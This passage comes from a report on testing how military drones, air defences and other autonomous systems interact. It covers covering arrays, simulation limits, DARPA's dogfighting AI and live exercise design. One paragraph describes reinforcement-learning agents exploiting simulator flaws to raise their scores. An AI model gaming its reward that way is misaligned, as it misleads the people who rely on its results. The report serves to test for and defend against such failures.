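The flight-test case mentioned earlier used STPA to find dozens of overlooked safety issues. But the quality of STPA's results can vary widely with the skill of the people doing it, and it does not directly measure how likely or severe an accident would be. It makes sense to include operators and engineers from every maker, because the engineers from one company would have had little reason to question what "mission complete" means.

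### Why nobody can test everything

Twelve systems form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Each system is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible groups of all sizes. Leaving out the empty group and the 12 systems on their own, there are 4,083 groups of two or more.

At ten tests a day, testers could try each pair once in a week. But suppose ten conditions, such as jamming, rain or a failed radio link, can each be present or absent. These have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, so testing every pair in every combination would take 67,584 tests, or more than 18 years. Testing every group in the same way would take about 4.2 million tests and more than 1,100 years. Different software versions would multiply these figures again.

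Planners can use the interaction map to shorten the list of pairs. For example, a mine-hunting boat and a drone that resupplies a mountain outpost may never affect each other, either directly or through a shared frequency, controller or data hub. Planners can drop such a pair as long as they record the reason. Each pair they keep still has 1,024 combinations of conditions.

### Covering every pair of conditions in six runs

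Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs because each run tests many combinations of settings at once. A tutorial by the American standards institute NIST (2019) gives the example of ten on-off settings, which would take 1,024 tests to cover completely. When that is too many, the tutorial recommends covering every combination within each small group of settings.

Testers can use a covering array, a table of tests in which every combination of settings for any two conditions appears at least once. For jamming and rain, for instance, the table must include a run with neither, one with both, and one with each alone. A stronger array does the same for any three or four conditions.

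*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest known arrays. Ten on-off conditions need only 6 runs to cover every pair of settings and 12 to cover every triple. The six-run array below follows the survey's construction, with conditions from the drone example. A 1 means the condition is on.

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
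|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation jammed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commander's radio link down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Air defence in automatic mode | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strike drone's identification equipment off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New software on scout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New software on strike drone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Night | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
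| Heavy rain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enemy drones nearby | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tired crew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every condition is off in run 1 and on in three of the other five runs, and no two conditions are on in the same three. Any two conditions are both on in at least one run, because two sets of three runs must overlap when there are only five to choose from. Since their three runs differ, each is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in run 1.

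Many testers would instead start with a normal run and then switch on a single condition in each later run. That takes 11 runs and covers only 135 of the 180 pairs of settings (75%). It misses every case in which two conditions occur together, such as a drone with no working identification equipment meeting an air-defence unit in automatic mode. The six-run array includes that case in run 2.

The number of runs grows slowly as testers add conditions. Seven runs can cover every pair among 15 on-off conditions, and eight can cover every pair among 35, according to Lawrence and colleagues' formula. Conditions with more settings require more runs. If testers divide altitude into five bands and distance into six, they need at least 30 runs, because those two conditions alone have 30 combinations.

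Planners can use the same arrays to choose which of the twelve systems take part in each run. If "on" means that a system is present, 7 runs cover every pair, 15 cover every triple and 24 cover every group of four. A single event with all twelve would also bring every pair together, but a third system might hide a problem between two others. For example, a drone that relays messages could hide that two other systems cannot communicate directly. Some runs in the array leave systems out, which gives testers a better chance of seeing such a problem. The scenario still has to make the systems interact, because sharing a range does not guarantee that they will.

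### What a covering array can miss

A failed run does not show which conditions caused the failure. Suppose run 4 fails, the other five pass, and the cause is one pair of settings. Fifteen pairs appear only in run 4, and any of them could be responsible. Testers can narrow this down by repeating run 4 up to ten times, changing a different condition each time. If the failure disappears when they switch the identification equipment back on, that equipment is probably part of the cause. They may also need to repeat each of these runs, because many autonomous systems do not behave the same way every time.

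One condition can also prevent a run from testing the others. If jamming stops the strike drone from taking off in run 2, testers cannot learn from that run how the air-defence unit treats the drone when its identification equipment is off. They would have to cover that pair in another run.

*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) proposes using covering arrays to test teams of autonomous systems. It suggests testing small components exhaustively where possible, then testing more sparsely as they are assembled into agents and teams. It also points out that interchangeable agents make some tests redundant. With five identical scouts, any of which might fail, there are 32 combinations of working and failed scouts, but only six possible numbers of working scouts, from zero to five. If the scouts' positions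 and roles don't matter, six tests are enough.

The framework illustrates these ideas with a hypothetical group of satellites and reports no test results. It requires testers to know the relevant conditions in advance and divide them into separate settings, which can be difficult. For example, a drone might fail only in thin mist at dawn, and testers could miss this if their only settings for visibility were "good" and "bad".

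A more serious objection concerns the assumption that makes covering arrays efficient, which is that each failure depends on a combination of only a few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* bases this assumption on research from 1999 to 2004, which found that most software failures resulted from one or two factors and nearly all from six or fewer. If no failure needs more than six factors, an array that covers every combination of settings for any six factors will include a run that can trigger each failure. Lawrence and colleagues' table shows that 116 runs are enough for ten on-off conditions.

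The evidence comes mainly from conventional software. Kuhn, a NIST computer scientist, summarised six studies in which the most complex failures involved four to six factors, but he called the data "certainly not conclusive". In one of the studies, the researchers had planted the errors.

Accidents in joint operations may involve more factors than a typical software fault. Official British accounts of the Tornado shootdown list at least five contributing causes. Some of these may not have been necessary for the accident, but testing only pairs of conditions could easily have missed the combination.

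Nobody has shown that a few factors are enough for agents that adapt. A drone's behaviour may depend on everything it encountered in its last 50 missions, and no column in the table represents that. The order of the runs may also matter if the drone learns from each one. Testers can reset its memory before each run, but then they are testing a drone with no experience, which may behave differently from the one in service. It might be better to include "new" and "experienced" as two settings of a condition, although experience can vary in many more ways than that.

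Lanus and Freeman (2025) acknowledge in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the conditions that affect an AI system may not be known beforehand, and that makers are reluctant to set limits on where it can work, since coping with new situations is a main reason for using AI. They also knew of no one who had used combinatorial methods to locate a fault in an AI system.

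There is some evidence that combinations of conditions matter for AI. An image classifier trained on aircraft in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a classifier trained in the north did just as well in the south. The northern images covered more of the feature pairs found in the southern images than the other way round. In another experiment, researchers left particular combinations of conditions out of a classifier's training to find out which ones mattered. Image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both of the experiment's measures of accuracy, while the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. Experiments like these could help testers choose the columns of an array, but these two involved single classifiers rather than teams of agents.

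Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) write in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* that combinatorial testing "can add confidence" in autonomous systems. This modest claim seems about right, because six well-chosen runs will probably find more failures than six chosen by habit, but passing all six is weak evidence that two adaptive systems are safe together.

### Ranking what remains

Even with covering arrays, the list will usually contain more interactions than a joint exercise has time to test. Valerdi (2010) described a planned software tool for ranking tests of teams of uncrewed systems by their value, accounting for cost, risk and schedule. Planners without such a tool can use four simpler criteria, which the table applies to the drone mission.

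| Interaction | Worst result | How often it could arise | Tested together before? | Similar past accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike drone dives when friendly radar sweeps it | The drone is lost | On every return | No | USS Gettysburg's crew took returning jets for missiles |
| Commander lifts the hold too soon | A drone is lost | Rarely | No | An order to ready Patriot launchers led to a shootdown |
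| Scout's video drowns out the strike drone's radio | The drone misses an order to abort and kills friendly troops | Whenever the drones fly close together | No | None known |
| Smoke hides the launcher | The force wastes a second strike | On most strikes | Yes, in a simulator | None known |

Ranking by **severity** puts the radio problem first, because it could kill people. But planners would see this only if they traced the failure to its consequences, since a few seconds of lost signal looks harmless on its own. Ranking by severity alone also puts too many tests at the top, because almost any interaction involving weapons could end in a death.

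**Likelihood** is how often an interaction is expected to occur. Considering it would have drawn attention to friendly aircraft flying past Patriot batteries in 2003, which happened far more often than missile attacks. Likelihood is hard to estimate for systems that are not yet in service, and troops find new uses for equipment. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later used against moving vehicles. An enemy who learns that jamming makes two allied systems attack each other will jam them as often as possible, so a condition that is rare in peacetime may be common in war.

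**Novelty** is useful when there is no data on likelihood, because planners know the least about pairs that have never worked together. A partner table shows which pairs those are. But a new pairing is not always more dangerous than an old one. The jets that Patriot and the Gettysburg shot down were all of types that had been in service for years, so ranking by novelty alone would have put them near the bottom.

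**Past accidents** prove that a type of failure can happen. They are most useful when planners look for the same cause in different systems. For example, the drone boat may have been trying to keep 80 metres from the boat towing it, which suggests testing any machine that keeps its distance from others and may also need to be towed, carried or refuelled. If a system has hardly been used, a lack of past accidents is only weak evidence that it is safe.

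Planners often score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This can give the same result for two problems that few commanders would consider equally important. For example, a fatal accident that almost never happens scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a trivial nuisance that happens every day scores 1 × 5 = 5.

It seems better to start with severity and test at least once every interaction that could plausibly kill people, using a simulator if a live test would be too dangerous. Planners can then use likelihood to decide which of these get more runs, or novelty where nobody can estimate likelihood. Past accidents are most useful for adding interactions that the mission trace missed. Planners should also keep some runs for combinations chosen at random from lower down the list, because all four criteria depend on what people already know or can imagine.

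### Signs of a poor list

Someone who has to judge a test plan can often find its weaknesses without knowing much about the systems. These are some common warning signs:

- **The pairings are all friendly.** The list may include only systems that already work together. If three makers each supply four of the twelve systems, there are 18 pairs from the same maker and 48 from different makers. A plan with 18 pairs can look thorough and still miss all 48. The list may also leave out enemy drones and civilian aircraft, so that nothing has to be told apart from anything else.
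- **Communications always work.** There should be tests with lost, late and contradictory messages, and with a link that fails halfway through a mission.
- **There are no people.** A commander who appears only as an "approve" button cannot misread a message, get tired or hand over to someone who missed the briefing.
- **Every interaction is a message.** The planners have probably forgotten movement and emissions, such as the radar sweep that made the strike drone dive.
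- **Only one thing goes wrong at a time.** This is a sign that the planners changed one condition per run.
- **No test says what would count as failure.** After the exercise, people will be tempted to call whatever happened a success.
- **Nothing has been left out.** With 4,083 possible groups, planners must have left out nearly all of them, and they should be able to show which ones they considered and why they dropped them.

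## Testing in simulation, and what it misses

Testing every pair of twelve systems in every combination of ten conditions would take more than 18 years on a range. In simulation, it would take a little over 11 hours if each test lasted one minute and 100 computers shared the work. Most tests of interactions will therefore be run in simulation. However, a simulation can produce only the effects its models allow, and accidents often come from effects that nobody thought to model.

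### Four kinds of simulated test

Simulated tests differ in how much of the real event they keep. The table uses the main types in the Department of Defense's guidebook.

| Test | What is real | What it can reveal | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive simulation | At most the system's software | Which of many thousands of conditions cause trouble | Each run is cheap but rests on many simplifying assumptions |
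| Processor in the loop | The software and the onboard computer | Decisions that come too late | It runs no faster than real time and needs the maker's hardware |
| Operator in the loop | The person at the controls, and often the onboard computer | Confusing displays and overloaded operators | It takes up trained operators' time, and they know nobody can get hurt |
| Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) | At least one vehicle and its crew, with simulated threats or partners | How a real machine moves and communicates in a large or dangerous scenario | It needs a range and complicated links between simulators |

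The onboard computer matters because a planner that takes 0.2 seconds to produce a plan on a powerful desktop might need 1.5 seconds on a drone's own processor. A drone flying at 40 metres per second would travel 60 metres in that time.

Constructive simulations often run faster than real time, but the Department of Defense warns that some decision software works properly only at normal speed. If the tests above were ten-minute missions that could not be sped up, they would take almost five days instead of 11 hours. Testers also need the decision software, which its maker may not want to hand over, so the guidebook suggests negotiating access in the contract. Without access, testers have to write their own imitation, so the simulation tests their guess about how the software behaves.

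The department recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding people and real vehicles as the system matures. The first real vehicle can be a stand-in. The guidebook describes software moving from simulated physics to small drones and then to a modified fighter before it flies on the aircraft it was written for.

### Using cheap runs to choose expensive ones

The guidebook's test cycle begins with a large batch of cheap simulated runs. For the strike drone that dives when a friendly radar sweeps it, testers might simulate 10,000 returns past the air-defence unit. They might find that the crew nearly always hold fire when the drone is above 1,500 metres and nearly always shoot when it is below 500. A live flight in either range would probably teach them little. They would learn more by flying the real drone past a real crew with simulated weapons at heights between 500 and 1,500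 metres, where the simulated results are mixed.

Suppose the simulation predicts that the crew will shoot in three of ten such flights, but in live tests they shoot in eight. According to the Department of Defense, a mismatch like this usually means that the simulation contains a flawed model or assumption. Perhaps the simulated crew wait for a second radar sweep before deciding, and real crews do not. The testers correct the model and repeat the whole batch, because the correction may change which heights the simulation finds safe. Once the simulated and live results agree, they add another system and start again.

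Testers can easily misuse this cycle by adjusting the model until it matches the ten flights already flown. To guard against this, they should use the corrected model to predict the results of new flights before those flights take place.

The cycle also leads testers to run fewer live tests in conditions that the simulation rates as safe. If the model leaves out something that matters at 2,000 metres, the simulation will show thousands of safe returns at that height, and nobody will fly there to check. Testers should keep a few live runs for conditions in which they expect no trouble.

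### Why failures between systems escape

A simulation contains only the interactions that its builders put in. If they model the scout's video link and the strike drone's radio separately, the video will never drown out the radio, even in a million simulated missions. Extra runs reduce statistical uncertainty but cannot correct this kind of error.

Linking models from different makers lets a simulation include some of the interactions between systems, but the models may rest on different assumptions. The same vehicle might be hidden behind trees in one simulator and in an open field in another. The Department of Defense notes, for example, that two popular simulation platforms, Unity and Unreal Engine, are harder to link because they handle rotation differently.

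Tests can also miss a failure when simulators exchange data too infrequently. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 60 metres per second each, and their simulators exchange positions once a second. The drones move 120 metres relative to each other between updates. They are within 30 metres of each other for only half a second, so about half of these near misses would not appear in the exchanged data.

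Simulated people are usually simpler than real ones. A simulated operator might always answer in five seconds and never forget which mode a system is in, so the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 could not happen in that simulation. Simulated enemies have a similar weakness. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Browne, Harp and colleagues, Air Force officers with test and combat experience, object that synthetic data contains only known variables and interactions, while a real enemy looks for something new.

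Agents that learn in a simulator can also exploit its flaws. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for actions that raise its score, whether or not they would work in reality. If a simulated aircraft can survive turns that would tear the wings off a real one, an agent may learn to make them. The problem may be hard to spot from the results, because the agent's score goes up.

Testers would normally find such errors through validation, checking that a model represents the real world well enough for its purpose. They can validate a model of one drone by flying it alone, but to validate a model of how two drones affect each other, they need data from flying both together, and the simulation was supposed to replace those flights. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that interaction data from real aircraft is scarce and costly, and often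 classified in defence work. Combat data is rarer still. Browne and colleagues date the last two documented American air-to-air kills of crewed fighters to 1999 and 2017.

Where live data exists, the guidebook recommends comparing the variability of the simulated and live results as well as their averages. Suppose two drones pass each other at distances of 90, 100 and 110 metres in simulation, and 40, 100 and 160 metres in live flights. Both averages are 100 metres, but only the live flights include a pass closer than 50 metres.

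### How errors multiply across domains

Small errors in separate models can produce a large error when the models are joined. For example, an uncrewed boat might report its position every ten seconds to an operator on a frigate. If three reports in a row go missing, the operator assumes the boat is lost and sends a second boat into the same narrow channel, where the two might collide.

Three teams build the simulation. The radio team measures the link in a calm harbour, where 10% of reports are lost. The sea team models how waves move the boat, but not how they affect its radio. The third team models the operator on rested volunteers, who act only after a third report goes missing. But in rough water, swell may block the boat's low antenna and raise the loss to, say, 40%, and a tired operator might act after only two missing reports.

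The table gives the chance that the next two or three reports all go missing, depending on how long the operator waits.

| | Calm sea, 10% of reports lost | Rough sea, 40% of reports lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Rested operator, acts after three** | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| **Tired operator, acts after two** | 1% | 16% |

The simulation predicts 0.1%, but the true figure on a rough night with a tired operator is 16%, or 160 times as high. The waves alone account for a 64-fold increase, because they make each report four times as likely to go missing and the operator's rule cubes that factor (4 × 4 × 4 = 64).

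These figures assume that each report is lost independently. If swell tends to block several in a row, the risk is higher. The second boat could raise it further by transmitting on the same frequency, causing more reports from both boats to be lost. Each team could validate its own model properly and still miss this failure, because it depends on both how waves affect a radio and how missing reports affect a tired person.

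### DARPA's dogfighting AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has taken AI pilots from a simulated dogfight to a real one. The agency started with a competition to find out whether AI could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a common simulator for eight teams and supplied practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the most advanced had been trained against earlier versions of itself.

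The final took place in August 2020. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat the other teams and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. The agent had trained on at least four billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. It won mostly by turning hard towards its opponent and shooting almost head-on with extremely accurate aim.

The simulator made that tactic more attractive than it would be in a real aircraft. Aviation Week lists several differences:

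- The agent had perfect information about both aircraft. It did not have to find its opponent with a radar or a camera.
- There was no gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long, so the agent never had to learn when to pull the trigger.
- Pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take shots too close to head-on. The simulator had no such rules, and both sides broke them routinely.
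- Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a tight turn.

DARPA acknowledged these limits. Its programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, told Fortune (2020) that "we pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". The Next Web (2020) quotes him warning that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact".

The follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), put AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes tests of the software, then the hardware, and only then live flights. The work required dozens of organisations, months of detailed planning and millions of dollars' worth of flight time.

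Ryan Hefron, who later managed the programme, said the simulations had included no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers added a limit on structural loads before the live flights.

The first AI flights took place in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the real jet fought simulated opponents, which let testers check how the AI handled a real aircraft without risking a collision with another. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, starting in defensive positions and gradually moving to attacking ones. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials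 kept the score secret, but that Hefron said gaps remained between simulated and real tests.

Wallin, who wrote CNAS's report on testing military AI, said that many of the novel behaviours that had excited people in simulation led test pilots to switch the AI off and end the test once it was flying a real aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks from the launch of the study.

That seems to conflict with what officials have said. Hefron told reporters that during the flights before the dogfights, the pilots never had to take control from the AI. According to an official statement on DVIDS, the American military's media service, they also did not use the safety switch at any point during the dogfights. The two sides may be counting different things. A pilot who ends a run early because the AI is flying badly might not describe that as having to take control. The X-62A also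 has automatic "safety trips", which one of its safety pilots told The Air Current protect the aircraft "very, very well", and Wallin may have been referring to some of those. Neither side says how many runs ended early, which would help settle the matter.

A later fix supports the substance of Wallin's account, though not his version of events. Shield AI, which supplied AI for the flights, explains in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, so its developers added a rule about closing on an opponent to the AI's training. Aggressive gun attacks had won the simulated contest. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Not all of those changes were corrections, but they suggest how much work remained after the simulations.

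In the real X-62A, the AI still had perfect information about its opponent, much as it had in the simulator. This was because the aircraft relied on a data feed from the opponent. Search estimates that such a feed might contain fewer than 100 values, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every second, some of it wrong. Search describes plans for a later Air Force programme, VENOM, to use sensor data from ordinary F-16s instead.

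A later project had more success in carrying skills from simulation to flight. In 2025, students at the Air Force's test pilot school and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles in a project called Have Remy. They randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the agents had to learn to adapt, then moved the best ones to increasingly realistic simulations. According to Aerospace America, at least five agents reached the final phase of about six flights, in which the real X-62A dodged simulated missiles. The participants agreed that the skills had carried over, but one agent still surprised the crew. To turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted them out of their seats. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed's engineers corrected code and loaded it back into the aircraft within hours.

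Random variation stops an agent from relying on one exact value, such as a particular amount of drag, but it does not add a coupling that the simulator lacks. ACE and Have Remy tested one AI-flown aircraft at a time, so they provide little evidence of how several would behave together. If a simulator for only two aircraft left out wing strength and the distance the aircraft must keep from each other, a simulation of a whole joint force will probably have larger gaps.

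### What only simulation can reach

Some failures are too rare to find in live tests. If two systems interfere dangerously on one flight in 20,000, the interference will almost certainly not occur in a hundred live flights. It should occur about ten times in 200,000 simulated flights, but only if the model includes its cause.

Other cases are too dangerous to stage, such as firing a real missile at a crewed aircraft. Some have to stay secret. For example, if a force used a new kind of jamming on an open range, a foreign ship or satellite could record it. Others are too large, since few countries could put 1,000 drones into the air for a test, let alone repeat it the next day with one setting changed.

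Simulation can also reveal emergent behaviour if the model includes its causes. Suppose 12 drones take off together and all arrive back at the same time with ten minutes of battery left. There are two landing pads, and each drone occupies one for four minutes. The drones land in pairs, so the last pair must wait 20 minutes. The first three pairs land safely, and the other six drones run out of power.

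A simulation that modelled only the batteries, the pads and the rule for returning would still produce six drone crashes in the first run, even though nobody had programmed that failure. It would also make it easy to test a remedy, such as launching one drone every two minutes.

Testers can repeat a simulated failure exactly, which is rarely possible outdoors. They can remove one system at a time, rerun the mission and see whether the failure disappears. This makes simulation useful after a live exercise as well as before it.

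### Shared tools and shared blind spots

*Safe and Effective*, the CNAS report, recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which might include shared models of the environment, friendly forces and enemy threats. Companies would not each have to build their own, and testers could compare results more easily. If one company's drone beats a simulated enemy 90% of the time and another's does so 70% of the time, the comparison means little unless both drones faced the same enemy. A correction to a shared model would also reach everyone who uses it.

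A mistake in a shared simulator affects every system tested in it. All eight teams in DARPA's competition used a simulator without the 500-foot rule, so none of their agents had to learn to keep its distance. Comparing the agents with each other would not have exposed the omission, however different their designs were. In the drone boat example, a shared radio model that left out waves would let every maker's boat pass, and the matching results would look like strong evidence that the boats worked.

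The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developers. This protects against a company designing a test to suit its own product, but not against an honest error in the government's model. When separately built simulators produce different results, testers can spot possible errors with little effort. They lose this check if everyone uses the same simulator.

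The shared tools are still worth having, because a dozen private simulators will contain plenty of mistakes too and be harder for outsiders to inspect. But it would be sensible to pay a different team to build a second model of any interaction that could kill people. The owners of the shared tools should also publish a list of effects they know are missing. The list will be incomplete, but it would at least stop users from assuming, for example, that the radio model accounts for sea waves.

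### Deciding whether to rely on a simulated result

A simulated failure and a simulated success need different treatment. If two drones collide in a simulation, someone can examine that run and often check it with one or two live flights. If they never collide, the result is only as good as the model, and there is no particular run to examine. These questions are mainly for judging a success:

- Could the failure have happened in this simulation at all? Testers can take the grid of interactions from their planning and mark each one that the simulator is able to produce. An unmarked interaction remains untested, no matter how many runs there were.
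- Which parts were real? The result is much weaker if the testers used an imitation of the software or an older version of it. The same goes for a simulated operator who never gets tired.
- Has anyone compared the model with live data on the same interaction? Data on each system alone is not enough. The best evidence is a prediction that somebody wrote down before the live test.
- Can the simulator reproduce a failure that really happened? If two systems clashed in an earlier exercise, testers can enter the same conditions and see whether they clash again. A simulator that shows a smooth mission is missing something.
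- Does the result survive reasonable changes to the assumptions? A plan that works when 10% of messages are lost and fails when 15% are lost depends on a number that few people will know in advance.
- Have experienced operators watched how the system succeeds? Pilots could see that DARPA's agents were flying too close to each other, which the score did not show. It costs much less to show them a recording early on than to find out in the air that they will not accept the system's behaviour.
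- Do the conditions of the planned operation lie within those that live tests have checked? A model that matched live flights in light winds with two drones may be badly wrong in a storm with twenty.

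## Running the live joint exercise

A live exercise can produce interactions that no simulator includes. Radios interfere with each other and batteries overheat, even if nobody modeled these problems. But an exercise is expensive and short. It yields evidence only if the planners allow for failures, have someone there to record them, and keep enough time to reproduce them.

### Writing down what would count as failure

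In the drone mission from the planning stage, a scout drone and a strike drone fly past a friendly air-defence unit. A good aim is to find out whether the unit's crew hold fire whenever a friendly drone is within range, including when the drone's identification equipment has failed. "Test the integration of the drones with air defence" would be a worse aim, because almost any outcome would satisfy it.

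The pass criterion might be no simulated shots at friendly drones in 60 returns, 20 of them with the equipment off. A crew that tended to shoot at one returning drone in 20 would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

Criteria should describe what the agents do, such as "The strike drone turned away within ten seconds of the abort order." A criterion that only requires the order to reach the drone tests the radio rather than joint behaviour.

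Planners should also write down what makes a run invalid, such as a drone that never came within range. Otherwise, people who dislike a result can find a reason to discard the run afterwards. Planners should name the decision that a failure would change, because an event isn't a test if units will receive the drones whatever happens, though it may still be good training.

### Building up from pairs

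Testers save time by beginning with pairs of systems and adding one system at a time, although the first days will look unimpressive to visitors. If twelve systems are first run together on the opening day, a failure could involve any of 66 pairs. If eleven already work together when the twelfth joins, a new failure probably involves the twelfth, so testers can start with the 11 pairs that include it.

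Armed forces already build up to large events in stages, though mostly by increasing the size of the force. The US Army's main recent example is Project Convergence Capstone 6 (PC-C6), a ten-day experiment in the Californian desert in July 2026. It centred on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype network that gives commanders shared data and AI tools. According to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, the 4th Infantry Division prepared with five smaller events and then an exercise for the whole division. Australian and New Zealand soldiers going to PC-C6 first spent two weeks in May testing robots together in South Australia, as the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports.

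Planners also have to mix manufacturers and nations in the field as well as on the list of participants. If each country has its own sector, which is simpler and safer, a Canadian drone may never fly over an American battery. Instead, a British scout could find targets for an American strike unit one day and swap roles with it the next. Planners should take the pairings from the list they drew up earlier, or participants will end up working with the partners they already know.

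### Scripts, free play and an opponent who can surprise

In a scripted trial, testers decide who does what and when so they can repeat the trial, while in free play, commanders on both sides pursue their missions as they see fit. Colonel Shaun Conlin of the Army's Futures and Concepts Command said PC-C6 had much more free play than earlier experiments. He said strict control had helped the Army improve NGC2 step by step, but gave too little feedback on whether it could withstand real combat (Borgeson, 2026, in *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*).

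Free play alone produces too few examples of any one interaction. If both drones return past the air-defence unit at the same moment in one mission out of five, 40 missions will give about eight cases, all under different conditions. Testers could script eight in a morning, but a script includes only what its writers imagined. It therefore makes sense to alternate the two, so that when free play produces something odd, testers can script it the next day and see whether it happens again. A ten-day exercise could reasonably leave two days unscheduled for these follow-up tests.

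The opposing force makes free play worthwhile. At PC-C6 this was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which is based at the training centre and whose regular job is to fight visiting units in exercises. Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British strike brigade, said that an opponent free to act made the event more demanding than a scripted simulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*.

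For a test of interactions, the opponent should also get credit for turning friendly systems against each other. It could fly its own drones among friendly ones returning to base, or jam only one ally's link. The opponent does need some limits, because heavy losses can end a test early. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes an American lieutenant who had one armoured vehicle and a few soldiers left by the end of the first day. He kept fighting with a drone, which was instructive, but a test that needed his whole platoon would have had to stop. Controllers can bring "destroyed" units back after an hour, as long as they record it.

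### Cutting communications, and restoring them

Testers should cut communication links without warning at critical moments, such as just after a commander has ordered a strike. They should also sometimes cut only some of the links, because a drone that has lost all contact with its operator behaves differently from one whose operator can still see it but no longer steer it.

Reconnection needs a separate test. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* quotes a soldier from the build-up to PC-C6 who watched data feeds return "seamlessly" once the simulated jamming ended. Even with the feeds restored, the machines may still have different plans. If a commander orders an attack at 10:02, cancels it at 10:05 and orders a new one at 10:09, a drone that was out of contact throughout might receive all three orders at 10:15. Testers need to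 see which order it follows and whether its partner follows the same one.

### Safety limits and stop rules

Safety rules can prevent the event that testers want to observe. If two drones fly towards each other at 30 metres per second each, the gap between them closes at 60 metres per second. If a safety officer needs five seconds to notice, decide and send a stop command, the gap shrinks by 300 metres in that time. The officer must act while the drones are still more than 300 metres apart, so the test cannot directly show whether they would have avoided each other at 50 metres.

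One way to avoid this problem is to fly them 150 metres apart in height while feeding each a false altitude, so that their software treats them as level. They can then safely simulate passing at 50 metres. This works only for machines that locate each other by position messages, because a camera would detect the real gap.

A stop rule should specify what the machine does when it stops. In the July 2025 accident off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit it. A command that halts every boat in place could create the same hazard. Planners may want three levels of stop: for a single vehicle, for an area and for the whole exercise. The command should go over a link that the opposing force isn't allowed to jam, and testers should try it on every vehicle beforehand. Anyone should be able to call a stop, but only the safety officer should be able to lift it.

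When a run is stopped, testers should record the stop as a test result. If they log a near collision as an interruption and rerun the mission, the worst runs will be missing from the data.

### Observers who have nothing to sell

A supplier's engineers know the system best and have the most to lose from a bad result, so someone else should observe the exercise. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that PC-C6 had more than 100 assessors on the ground. Evaluators from the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the programme offices, paired soldiers' comments with measurements from the network.

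The division also kept suppliers out of the training area, so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the event more realistic but the failures harder to explain. A spokesman for Teledyne, which makes one of the drones, told DefenseScoop that the company had very little time to train the operators, and suppliers could not quickly tell an operator's error from a malfunction. A compromise would be to keep the suppliers' engineers in a building off the range, where they can answer questions about a failure once the observers have saved the logs. The engineers should not touch the equipment unless someone records what they change.

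### When training and testing conflict

Commanders want an exercise to run smoothly, while testers want to see failures and be able to repeat them. NATO's Unified Vision exercises show what happens when nobody settles this difference beforehand.

Unified Vision takes place every two years and brings several nations together to practise gathering and sharing intelligence. A NATO research group studied the 2018 event, which lasted two weeks at an American air base in Germany and combined a traditional exercise with simulated sensors and weapons. The group interviewed participants, watched them work and surveyed them before, during and after. Stensrud, Haugen and Valaker (2023), in *Unified Vision-Series of Military Exercise*, set out three conditions for a true experiment and reported that the event did not always meet them:

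- Chance decides which participants work under which conditions.
- Everyone under the same condition gets the same treatment.
- The investigators control anything else that might affect the outcome.

During the exercise, the organisers removed operators, introduced unplanned systems and changed the plan. They also modified command and information systems while people were using them. Some participants had to use a support system that was unfit for purpose, and spent a lot of time working around it.

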